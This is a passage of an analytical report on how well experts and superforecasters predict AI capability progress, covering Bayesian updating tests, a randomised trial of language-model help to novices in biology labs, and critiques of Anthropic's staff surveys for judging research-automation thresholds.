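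On the weapons question, many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent truly novel threats. But they underestimated how soon a model would reach the high level in another way, by giving enough help to someone with basic training. Even so, the three results are weak evidence of bad calibration. If the forecast probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, all three would happen 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.65). They would all happen more often if the events tended to occur together. How the questions resolved also depended on OpenAI's own decisions, and a company may raise a level because it can't rule out a danger.

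### Domain experts and superforecasters

On the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave the actual results more than twice the probability that superforecasters did. This may be because experts expect their own fields to advance quickly, rather than because they understood AI better. Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but there it made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

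More recent comparisons don't consistently favour experts or superforecasters. In the biorisk study, both groups expected AI to take several more years to match the virologists. In LEAP, their median forecasts for the time horizon in 2026 differ by only six minutes. But the median superforecaster now expects an AI system that completes eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert expects one by 2030. Superforecasters typically spent 90 minutes on each of LEAP's first three surveys and experts spent 44, so effort could explain some differences between the groups.

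Superforecasters came closest to predicting the result of a trial that tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median superforecaster expected 16% of novices with language models to complete three core tasks, and the median virologist expected 40%. In the trial, only 5% completed them. The differences between the groups of forecasters weren't statistically significant because the groups were so small.

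Short-term accuracy hasn't shown whose long-term views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

### Many misses, little independent evidence

One advance in AI can raise many scores at once, so counting each missed forecast separately overstates the evidence about forecasters' calibration. OpenAI's o3 alone raised the best score from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath.

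Suppose a forecaster gives a median for each of ten benchmarks, and all ten scores come out higher. If the results were independent, this would happen to a well-calibrated forecaster once in 1,024 times. Now suppose instead that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each score has a 90% chance of exceeding the median if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each forecast is still a correct median, but the chance that all ten scores exceed their medians is now:

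(0.9¹⁰ + 0.1¹⁰) / 2 = 17%

A forecaster who habitually underestimates AI might miss all ten in this way 70% of the time. At that rate, the misses favour that habit by a likelihood ratio of about 700 if the results are independent, but only 4 if they share a cause.

The same correction applies to the comparison between experts and superforecasters. Multiplying the probabilities each group gave to the four AI results in the 2022 tournament yields a ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. If one surge in AI progress produced all four results, they count as only one independent question, and the ratio falls to the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8 to 1.

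More benchmark questions won't solve this. A researcher needs about 80 independent questions to measure, within ten percentage points, how often events forecast at 70% happen. If the results have a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula for the effective number of experts implies that 80 questions provide about as much information as two independent ones. Sarma and colleagues think the evidence for earlier AGI is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved in that direction. But all three respond to the same advances in AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

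The timing of resolution also creates a bias. A forecast of the highest score by the end of 2026 can prove too low in January, but nobody can show that it was too high until December. LEAP's early results could therefore reveal only underestimates. Forecasts of dates have the same problem. Suppose an expert gives each of 13 capabilities a 15% chance of arriving within a year and a median date in the 2030s. If she is well calibrated, about two will arrive in that year. Someone who looked only at those two would conclude that her forecasts were many years too late. The biorisk study also had 13 capability scenarios, and the institute reported that AI had met one of them and probably another. That would be a bad sign for the experts' accuracy if they had given each scenario a 1% chance of happening so soon, but not if they had given each 15%.

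The 2022 tournament and the survey for 2025 are less vulnerable to this problem, because many of their questions had fixed dates and would resolve however fast progress was. Forecasters in both still somewhat underestimated progress, especially in 2022.

### Could forecasters simply move every date earlier?

The virology and programming forecasts were both about five years too late, but subtracting five years from every forecast date would not make them all accurate. It would move the LEAP experts' median for completing eight-hour tasks from 2030 to 2025, and in April 2026 the record was still 1.5 hours.

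Shortening the remaining wait by a fixed proportion avoids impossible dates, but nobody knows the right proportion. The virology forecast needed a drastic correction, the 2025 forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath needed almost none, and the 2025 forecast for SWE-bench Verified needed one in the other direction. Forecasters also learn. Superforecasters gave the lowest probabilities to rapid AI progress in 2022, but they now give earlier dates than LEAP's experts for both eight-hour tasks and ForecastBench. If they have already corrected their mistake, adjusting their new forecasts for it would count the same evidence twice.

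The more serious difficulty is that reaching a benchmark score isn't the same as reaching a capability threshold. In a study described by Scale AI, novices with language models beat novices with only the internet on nearly all the biological tasks, but they did all the tasks on computers. In the laboratory trial, where novices had to handle real materials, forecasters overestimated how much language models would help. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, after o3 had matched the top team of virologists.

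A forecaster may therefore expect AI to pass a test too late and expect practical help to follow too soon. Suppose she predicts that a system will pass a virology test in 2031 and give novices dangerous help in 2032. The system passes in 2025. Moving both dates six years earlier puts the dangerous help in 2026. But if practical help comes six years after the test, the right date is 2031, and her original forecast was only a year off. Recalibration would need separate corrections for the two stages, and forecasters have very few resolved predictions about the second.

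## Do experts revise their forecasts as Bayes' rule requires?

Accuracy alone doesn't show how well a forecaster revises her forecasts, because it also depends on her prior. She can revise perfectly from a poor prior, or start from a good one and ignore everything she learns. It is also hard to compare each revision with the strength of the evidence behind it, because people rarely agree on how strong a piece of news about AI is. Economists have developed a test that avoids this problem because it needs only the record of someone's probabilities over time.

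### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a testable consequence of conservation of expected evidence, the principle that a probability should equal the average of its possible future values. A forecaster's movement is the sum of the squared changes in her probability, p. Her uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when she is sure either way. If she follows Bayes' rule, her movement equals the fall in her uncertainty on average, whatever the evidence is.

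The proof is short. If her probability changes from p to q, then:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. Since the average of q is p, the right side averages zero.

The table applies this to the earlier test, using a prior of 20%. In that test, 90% of models over a threshold pass, as do 30% of the others.

| Result | Chance | New probability | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
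|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 42% | 43% | 0.052 | −0.085 |
| Failure | 58% | 3.4% | 0.027 | 0.127 |
| Average | | 20% | 0.038 | 0.038 |

A pass leaves the forecaster less certain than before, so the two columns match only on average. If she eventually learns the truth, her uncertainty falls from 0.16 to zero, so her total movement should average 0.16. But if she reacts too weakly, moving only to 30% after a pass and 13% after a failure, her total movement averages 0.141, which is 12% too little. Overreacting to evidence or neglecting the prior produces too much movement.

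One person's forecasts on a single question can show too much movement, measured as the sum of squared changes in probability. If the forecasts start at 50% and the question is eventually settled, a Bayesian's movement exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time. A swing from 10% to 90% and back adds 1.28, so three such swings would be strong evidence that the forecaster isn't following Bayes' rule.

The record of a forecaster's estimates on a single question can't show that she revises too little. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that AI will cross a capability threshold within five years, and she updates every month. If no crossing comes, she lowers her probability slightly each month until it reaches zero, and her squared changes add up to only about 0.004. The average total for a Bayesian who starts at 50% is 0.25. Her small revisions are still consistent with Bayes' rule, because half of such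 forecasts should end without a crossing. To test whether forecasters revise too little, researchers need records on many questions, including some on which the event happened.

People who ignore all evidence can also pass the test. If a forecaster stays at 20% until the answer is announced, the squared change in her forecast is 0.8² a fifth of the time and 0.2² otherwise, which averages exactly 0.16, as the test requires. Augenblick and Rabin point out that she looks like a Bayesian who received no evidence before the announcement.

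Revisions to AI forecasts are also harder to test because many forecasters publish dates instead of probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational person, unless an observer also knows how uncertain she was. If the observer does know, a similar rule applies: the squared changes in her expected date should add up, on average, to the fall in the variance of her distribution. For example, a forecaster whose distribution for a date has a standard deviation of five years should expect her squared changes to total 25 by the time the event occurs. That could be one change of five years or 25 changes of one year. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in April 2026 it moved them earlier. The dates alone can't show that anyone reasoned badly. The rule also doesn't apply to these dates, because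 they were medians and it covers only means.

### Drifts that break no rule

Suppose a forecaster believes that, until a capability arrives, its chance of arriving stays constant at a rate of 10% a year. The probability that it hasn't arrived after t years is then e^(−0.1t), which falls to one half at 6.9 years. At the start of 2026, her median arrival date is late 2032. If the capability hasn't arrived by the start of 2027, her median moves to late 2033, and if it still hasn't arrived by the start of 2030, her median moves to late 2036. She has made no mistake, even though her median is always about seven years away.

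The forecaster's mean arrival date is always ten years away, so a year without an arrival moves it one year later. But each year also began with a 9.5% chance of an arrival, which would have moved the mean about 9.5 years earlier. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out.

In Davidson's model for AGI, the median arrival date moves two years later for each year that passes without AGI. With his central first-trial probability of 1/300 and 70 failed years, the median wait is 369 years (ignoring the chance that AGI is impossible), and after another failed year it is 370. A receding date is suspicious when it conflicts with what the forecaster says about the process. If she believes that the chance of arrival rises every year, her median wait should shrink as time passes without an arrival. If it stays at seven years, she must have changed her mind about something and should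 be able to explain what changed.

For a similar reason, the probability that a capability will arrive by a fixed deadline drifts down whenever time passes without its arrival, as in the earlier example of crossing dates. A small chance that the capability arrives, which would raise the probability to 100%, balances this likely decline.

Forecasts on questions without a deadline can drift too. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a model is over a threshold and then runs the same test as before. The model has a 78% chance of passing, which would raise her estimate to 92%, and a 22% chance of failing, which would lower it to 36%. Her estimate will probably rise, but she has no reason to raise it in advance, because the possible fall is much larger than the possible rise. An estimate that starts on one side of 50% typically moves further in that direction in small steps, with an occasional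 large step back.

Repeated revisions in the same direction look even more suspicious in hindsight. If AI is progressing faster than a forecaster first believed, most new results will suggest earlier dates, and her forecasts will keep moving earlier as she learns. She should have made these revisions all at once only if she could have known at the start which way the evidence would point.

Across roughly 1,000 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast tended to fall back the day after a rise. If forecasters updated slowly, as critics have claimed, one rise would tend to be followed by another. The reversals are probably noise, because they were strongest on questions with few forecasts. On the questions with the most forecasts, changes did tend to continue slightly the next day. The correlation between one day's change and the next was perhaps 0.1, so one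 day's change explains about 1% of the variation in the next day's.

A group's forecast can lag behind the evidence even if every member revises correctly on returning to the question. Suppose a new result should move everyone from 30% to 50%, and a different fifth of the forecasters return and revise each day. The median stays at 30% for two days and jumps to 50% on the third.

### Too little or too much

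Psychologists can test updating more directly in a laboratory, where they know how strong the evidence is. Ward Edwards and his colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind in the 1960s. In a typical version, one bag contains 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another contains 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Participants state the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

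Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The four extra reds therefore give a likelihood ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30, and a probability of 97%. Most people say something between 70% and 80%. An answer of 75% corresponds to a ratio of 3, as if they had seen one or two extra reds. Edwards called this conservatism, and estimated that people need between two and five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should.

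It is hard to know how far this result applies to experts. Some participants may avoid extreme numbers. Others may discount the evidence out of habit, which serves them well outside the laboratory, where evidence is rarely as independent as draws from a bag. Someone who reads four news stories about the same benchmark result is right to count them as little more than one.

Later experiments also found that many people make the opposite error and neglect base rates, for example by treating a positive medical test as near-proof of a rare disease. In the earlier test example, a forecaster who ignored the 20% prior would raise the estimate to 75% after a pass, instead of 43%.

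*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) offers a way to reconcile these findings by proposing that people can usually tell whether evidence should raise or lower their estimate but are unsure by how much. Someone who triples her odds after any favourable result, for example, reacts far too strongly to a result with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and far too weakly to one with a ratio of 30. If AI forecasters behave like this, they will overreact to the benchmark scores that arrive every week and underreact to the rare result that should change their minds.

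In the largest set of real forecasts, people revised their estimates too much overall. Augenblick and Rabin analysed 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' estimates moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Careless typing or rounding is unlikely to explain this, since the random errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50%. Some volunteers also seem consistently more prone to excess movement than others. Among those who made an above-average number of estimates, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second.

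On this evidence, an analyst shouldn't assume that experts revise too little and enlarge all their revisions to compensate. However, the volunteers answered questions about politics, and the organisers paid them for taking part rather than for accuracy. They could also revise whenever they liked, which most surveys of AI experts don't allow.

### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The best direct evidence about AI comes from the randomised laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in the summer of 2025, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without instruction on tasks that model the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.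 A random half could use the internet and the leading language models without their usual safety filters, and the other half could use only the internet. The main measure was the share who completed three core tasks.

The 77 forecasters predicted that share for each group before the results were known.

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster (30 people) | 8% | 16% |
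| Median virologist (17 people) | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The medians of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups. This ranking has weak statistical support. If virologists didn't really differ from everyone else, a gap as large as the one in their forecasts for the language-model group would appear about 6.5% of the time. For the gap between superforecasters and all the experts combined, the figure is 24%, and for the internet-only forecasts it is 73%. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, the three groups kept the same order more than three-quarters of the time, which is modest support.

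Active Site was also too optimistic. It had planned the size of the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without the models and 40.4% with them.

The result is stronger evidence about the difficulty of the tasks than about the effect of the models. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without. Those numbers are strong evidence against a 27% success rate, but weaker evidence against the relative improvement that the forecasters expected, which was 27/12, or 2.25 times. If the models made no difference, nine successes would split four to five about 24% of the time, compared with about 8% if the models multiplied the success rate by 2.25. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 3. A forecaster who had given even odds to "no help" and "2.25 times" should now give 76% to "no help" and 24% to "2.25 times".

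Hong and colleagues reach a similar view by a different method. Their 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. After seeing the data, they added an analysis that pools all five tasks. In that analysis, the models appear to make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps.

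Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, novices with language models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while novices without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. The first group was learning from experience of using the models, which the second group lacked.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the result, and largely abandoned their earlier expectations of the models. For a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, their median forecast was that 7% of the language-model group would succeed, rising to 11% by 2030. A large revision was reasonable. If a forecaster's original 27% carried as much weight as ten past cases, adding four successes in 77 attempts gives (2.7 + 4)/87, or 7.7%. However, they expected newer models to add surprisingly little to that rate.

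The forecasters revised their estimates of catastrophe much less. Parry and colleagues had asked for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters (40%) lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, although Parry and colleagues' summary says that most revised downwards. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.67.

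A move of this size can be rational. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that language models make novices five times as successful, which would put the risk at 0.7%, and an 80% chance that they don't help, which would put it at 0.2%. Her overall estimate is then 0.3%. The trial's four-to-five split is about 33 times as probable if the models don't help, so it almost rules out the fivefold improvement and lowers her estimate to 0.2%. She should lower it less if she thinks the models of 2028 will help novices even though those of 2025 didn't.

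Leaving the estimate unchanged can also be rational. Someone who worries mainly about laboratory accidents or government weapons programmes learns almost nothing relevant from a trial with novices. In a post for METR (2026), one of the researchers who ran the trial says that the result led several people to lower their estimates somewhat. The researcher also warns that such trials may understate what AI can do in the real world, because participants may be slow to learn how to use the models (40% of those with access never uploaded an image) and other developers may need months to build useful tools on top of them.

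Under Bayes' rule, forecasters whom the trial's result surprised should revise more than those who expected it, but they did not. Six of the 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial most accurately lowered their outbreak estimate, as did 20 of the other 50, which is 40% of each group. The accurate group's median estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, a larger proportional drop than in the other group. Fifteen people are too few to prove much, and even the accurate forecasters may have expected somewhat more success than there was. But the pattern suggests that something besides the result moved the estimates. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then, and their estimates converged, so some were probably following the group.

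### Medians and hypothetical results

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how they would estimate the outbreak risk given different results from a 2026 trial. The median estimate was 0.3% if only 5% of participants succeeded and 1.3% if half did. If 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, it was 0.7%.

If treated as one person's answers, these figures suggest that the forecasters reacted too little. In them, lowering the success rate from 25% to 5% cuts the risk by more than half. The real forecasters had expected a rate of 27% and learned that it was 5%, but their median forecast of the risk fell by only a third. The figures also imply that someone who expected 27% should have started with a forecast well above 0.3%. The comparison is loose because a result in 2026 would concern newer models and leave less time before 2028.

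It is also a comparison of medians, which can look inconsistent even when every forecaster is coherent, as with the Metaculus questions. Here the counts show that the median change among the 65 forecasters was zero. The median forecaster's likelihood ratio was therefore 1, and the 0.67 calculated from the group medians may not describe any individual forecaster.

A group's median can drift in a predictable direction even when every member is rational. Suppose three forecasters each think a trial is equally likely to show a low or a high success rate.

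| | Risk now | After a low result | After a high result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Forecaster 3 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Median | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Each person's present estimate is the average of her two possible future estimates. The group's median, however, either falls or stays the same, and on average it drops from 0.3% to 0.2%. The group's mean is 0.3% now and either 0.17% or 0.43% afterwards, so on average it stays at 0.3%.

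A fairer test would check whether each forecaster changed her views as much as she had said she would. A researcher would need the individual answers to do this. Active Site had wanted the forecasters to state in advance how different results would change their views.

A comparison of two panels hints at underreaction to stronger evidence. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert expected the annual risk of an epidemic to rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists. AI had done so before the trial's forecasters gave their first estimates, but their median was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader kind of disaster. These forecasters may never have accepted the earlier panel's reasoning, and some may not have known about the virology result. Still, a developer who had planned around the earlier panel's forecast would have expected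 the later estimate to be higher.

### The same question nine months later

The Forecasting Research Institute tracked the same people over a longer period through its LEAP panel, asking them in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026 how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Panelists spread their probability over the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

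Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between them. The public's average rose by only 0.07.

The experts moved by a fifth of a point over nine months of rapid AI progress, which is close to what a rough calculation from Augenblick and Rabin's rule for expected values suggests is reasonable. A full point is the difference between credit cards and electricity. In 2026 the experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, with the rest lower down. That implies a variance of about 1.5, depending on how the remainder is spread. If evidence arrives evenly over the 15 years to 2040, nine months should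 bring a twentieth of the total squared movement, or about 0.075. The square root is 0.27, so a typical change would be about a quarter of a point.

By that standard, many individuals changed their forecasts too much. The 26% who moved by more than a point alone contribute at least 0.26 to the average squared change, over three times the expected amount. The true excess may be larger, because averaging many people's distributions tends to overstate how uncertain each person is. The large revisions were split 15 to 11 in direction, whereas one would expect most of them to go the same way if those nine months had been unusually informative.

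Some of the movement is probably noise. A panelist who has forgotten last year's answer and reads the scale slightly differently will appear to have changed her mind. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) applied the same test to a national survey of the wages people expected to be offered, and found more than five times as much movement as the fall in uncertainty justified. The paper's simulations suggest that measurement error can't explain all of it, but a ratio that high shows how unstable survey answers can be. LEAP could measure the noise by asking some panelists the same question twice within a few weeks, when little had happened in between.

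## Can the people who build AI systems serve as the experts?

Most expert panels judge AI systems that their members have never used. A developer's own staff work with a new model before its release, see the internal test results, and notice failures that benchmark scores don't reflect. Outsiders have much less access. For example, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to vetted partners, so most outside experts could not try it.

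When a threshold concerns AI research, the people who build AI systems are also the domain experts. Until early 2026, Anthropic's main threshold of this kind was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Few people outside Anthropic know what that job involves.

A developer also has to rely on staff judgement when it runs out of useful tests. Anthropic could easily rule out that a model had reached the capability threshold if it scored below certain levels on the tests. Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached those levels, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of them. Failing would have been strong evidence that a model couldn't do a researcher's job, but passing was much weaker evidence that it could, because the tests covered tasks that take a person hours, while a researcher has to manage projects that last weeks.

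### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic already listed an internal survey of model use in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the report it published with that model in May 2025. Surveys became more important as the tests became less informative.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool, Claude Code. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, then estimated how much it raised their productivity and judged whether it could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher's work. Two called it a near-complete replacement, with significant caveats, but none thought it had crossed that threshold.

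Anthropic's rule treated the survey as evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold if fewer than half the participants thought it could automate the job and their median productivity boost was below three times. This rule is lenient, because eight of the 18 participants could have said the model was over the threshold without changing the outcome. Meeting the productivity condition also depended on using the median. The median improvement was 100%, or twice the output, but the mean was 220%, or 3.2 times the output, which is above the limit.

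For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 people and deliberately included staff from general research channels and infrastructure roles. It asked them whether, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan and act), the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already replace one.

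Several of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as a very low estimate of how much the model helped them. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as none out of 16. It based its decision that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold primarily on this survey.

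| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| How Anthropic chose them | Mostly heavy users | A broader mix | Not stated |
| Said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Thought it might within three months | Not reported | 3 (above 50%) | 4 (50%) |
| Follow-up | None reported | Only with the five above | None |
| Weight in the decision | One of several inputs | Main basis | Supporting evidence |

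METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the Opus 4.6 survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. Even if all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance of a replacement, the survey would have found that nobody expected one.

METR also thought the wording might have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told participants at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether stricter safeguards applied, and put the key question in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

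The selective follow-up is more than the minor issue METR rated it. Questioning only the people who answered "likely" can lower the count of such answers but can't raise it. Anthropic had a good reason to query inconsistent answers, but it could have checked all 16 responses for them. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five respondents hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of the five never directly answered the clarified question, so the accurate result was 15 out of 16, with one answer missing.

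Whether five staff say "yes" or none do matters a great deal to a Bayesian forecaster. Suppose, as an invented example, that staff say "yes" 60% of the time about a model that is over the threshold and 15% of the time about one that is not. If their errors are independent, five yeses and 11 noes have a likelihood ratio of about 1/4, while 16 noes have a ratio of about 1/170,000. If their errors are so correlated that the 16 answers carry roughly as much information as two independent ones, the ratios are about 0.85 and 1/4. The original answers then provide almost no evidence either way, and most of the evidence against a crossing comes from the follow-up.

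METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this view on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research. Anthropic's staff had neither kind of evidence before the release.

### A different threshold for Mythos Preview

By the time Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it had changed the threshold. A model now had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. In its staff survey, Anthropic still asked about replacing one entry-level employee.

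A clear "no" to that question would rule out AI replacing the whole research staff, but it would not rule out AI doubling the pace of progress. METR raised this objection when it reviewed the case for Opus 4.6. Progress might become much faster if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction. Anthropic thinks AI is unlikely to speed up progress dramatically without being able to replace staff broadly, and expects that any narrow ability powerful enough to do so would be obvious to its staff.

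This time Anthropic didn't question the participants again, although it suspected that this would have lowered the numbers. It based its decision mainly on daily use of the model, as judged by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees its safety framework. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for this judgement was hard to explain to others, and that it was less confident than it had been about any earlier model.

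Anthropic published examples of the model's mistakes to convey the officer's impression. In one, the model wrote a long technical tutorial in which the user kept finding factual errors, even after asking for a check. The examples show what the staff mean by poor judgement, but they are weak evidence about whether the model is over the threshold. Anthropic found them by searching internal reports of problems, and such a search would probably find some bad failures even if the model were over the threshold. The likelihood ratio depends on how often the model fails compared with a human researcher, which a list of failures can't show.

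Later decisions build on earlier ones. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. Comparing models is easier than judging each one separately, but if the staff misjudged the first model, the mistake carries over to the next. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* argues that the revised threshold is too high and that Anthropic should say so if a model has crossed the old one.

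### How much faster does AI make the staff?

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside the company knows what question the staff answered.

"Four times as productive" could mean that redoing last week's work without AI would take four times as long, or that AI helps the company as much as if every employee worked four times as fast. The two measures can give very different results. An engineer might spend six hours on work that AI doesn't speed up, and two hours using AI to make charts that would have taken her 26 hours by hand. Redoing it all without AI would take 32 hours instead of eight, so by the first measure she is four times as productive. But if the charts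 were worth no more than two hours of her ordinary work, AI hasn't helped the company at all.

The choice of meaning can change a forecast by years. The author of the Redwood post thinks a true fourfold increase in employees' working speed would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. The estimate assumes that research progress depends on both labour and computing power for experiments, and that better research accounts for about two-thirds of overall AI progress, with larger training runs providing the rest:

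speed of AI progress = 2/3 × (labour speed-up)^0.55 + 1/3

By this formula, AI progress doubles when employees work about 5.3 times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling it would take about a 40-fold uplift, roughly ten times what it had observed. Under the formula, a 40-fold uplift would make progress 5.4 times as fast, so either the two sides have very different models of AI research or Anthropic's staff weren't estimating working speed. The Redwood author suspects that employees are really working about 1.55 times as fast, which would make AI progress only 1.2 times as fast. If convinced that they were really working four times as fast, the author would cut the median wait for full automation of coding from four years to about 1.3.

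Even with a clear question, people may misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools from early that year. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI than without it.

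The newer tools may help much more. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though the uncertainty range for both estimates included no effect. METR considered the figures unreliable, and probably too low, because some developers avoided submitting tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The trials therefore can't provide a correction for the estimates of Anthropic's staff, who use different models for different work. They do show that people who use a tool every day can still misjudge its effect.

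METR cites the first trial as a reason to doubt Anthropic's survey, and is especially sceptical that staff can judge what better scaffolding would add to a model they have barely used. Anthropic's own tests support that doubt. In one task, Opus 4.6 sped up a program 190-fold with the company's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one.

Staff at Anthropic also seem to have overestimated Mythos Preview at first. In the early weeks of internal use, several people claimed that it had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic investigated, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a person's idea rather than its own. Anthropic notes that it investigated only the positive claims, so it wouldn't have found any contributions that staff had overlooked.

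### Anthropic's research automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that rates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

An index based on work records avoids asking people how productive they feel. It also produces a series that a forecaster can extend, as with the time horizon. But the models doing the rating could give Claude too much credit. If Claude led 10% of the work in August, and the raters wrongly credited it with leading 18% of the rest, the index would be 26% (10% + 0.18 × 90%).

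The low figure for February is useful evidence against an error that large, because raters who wrongly credited Claude with 18% of other people's work could not have produced a total below 1%. This holds only if the same model, with the same instructions, rated both months, and if the work hadn't changed in a way that made the mistake easier to make. People could check for the error by rating a random sample of the work themselves, without seeing the model's ratings.

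Claude's share of the work is also hard to convert into a speed-up. If Claude took over 26% of a fixed amount of work and needed no human time, the staff would finish in 74% of the time, making them 1.35 times as fast. The gain is smaller if supervision takes time or if Claude leads projects that nobody would otherwise have started.

### Do industry forecasters expect different things?

Company leaders have made aggressive forecasts. In December 2024, Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Yet near the end of 2025, none of the 18 staff Anthropic surveyed thought Opus 4.5 could replace an entry-level researcher.

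Forecasts from industry members of the LEAP panel don't differ from other members' forecasts in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from the panel's four professional groups in the first three surveys. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

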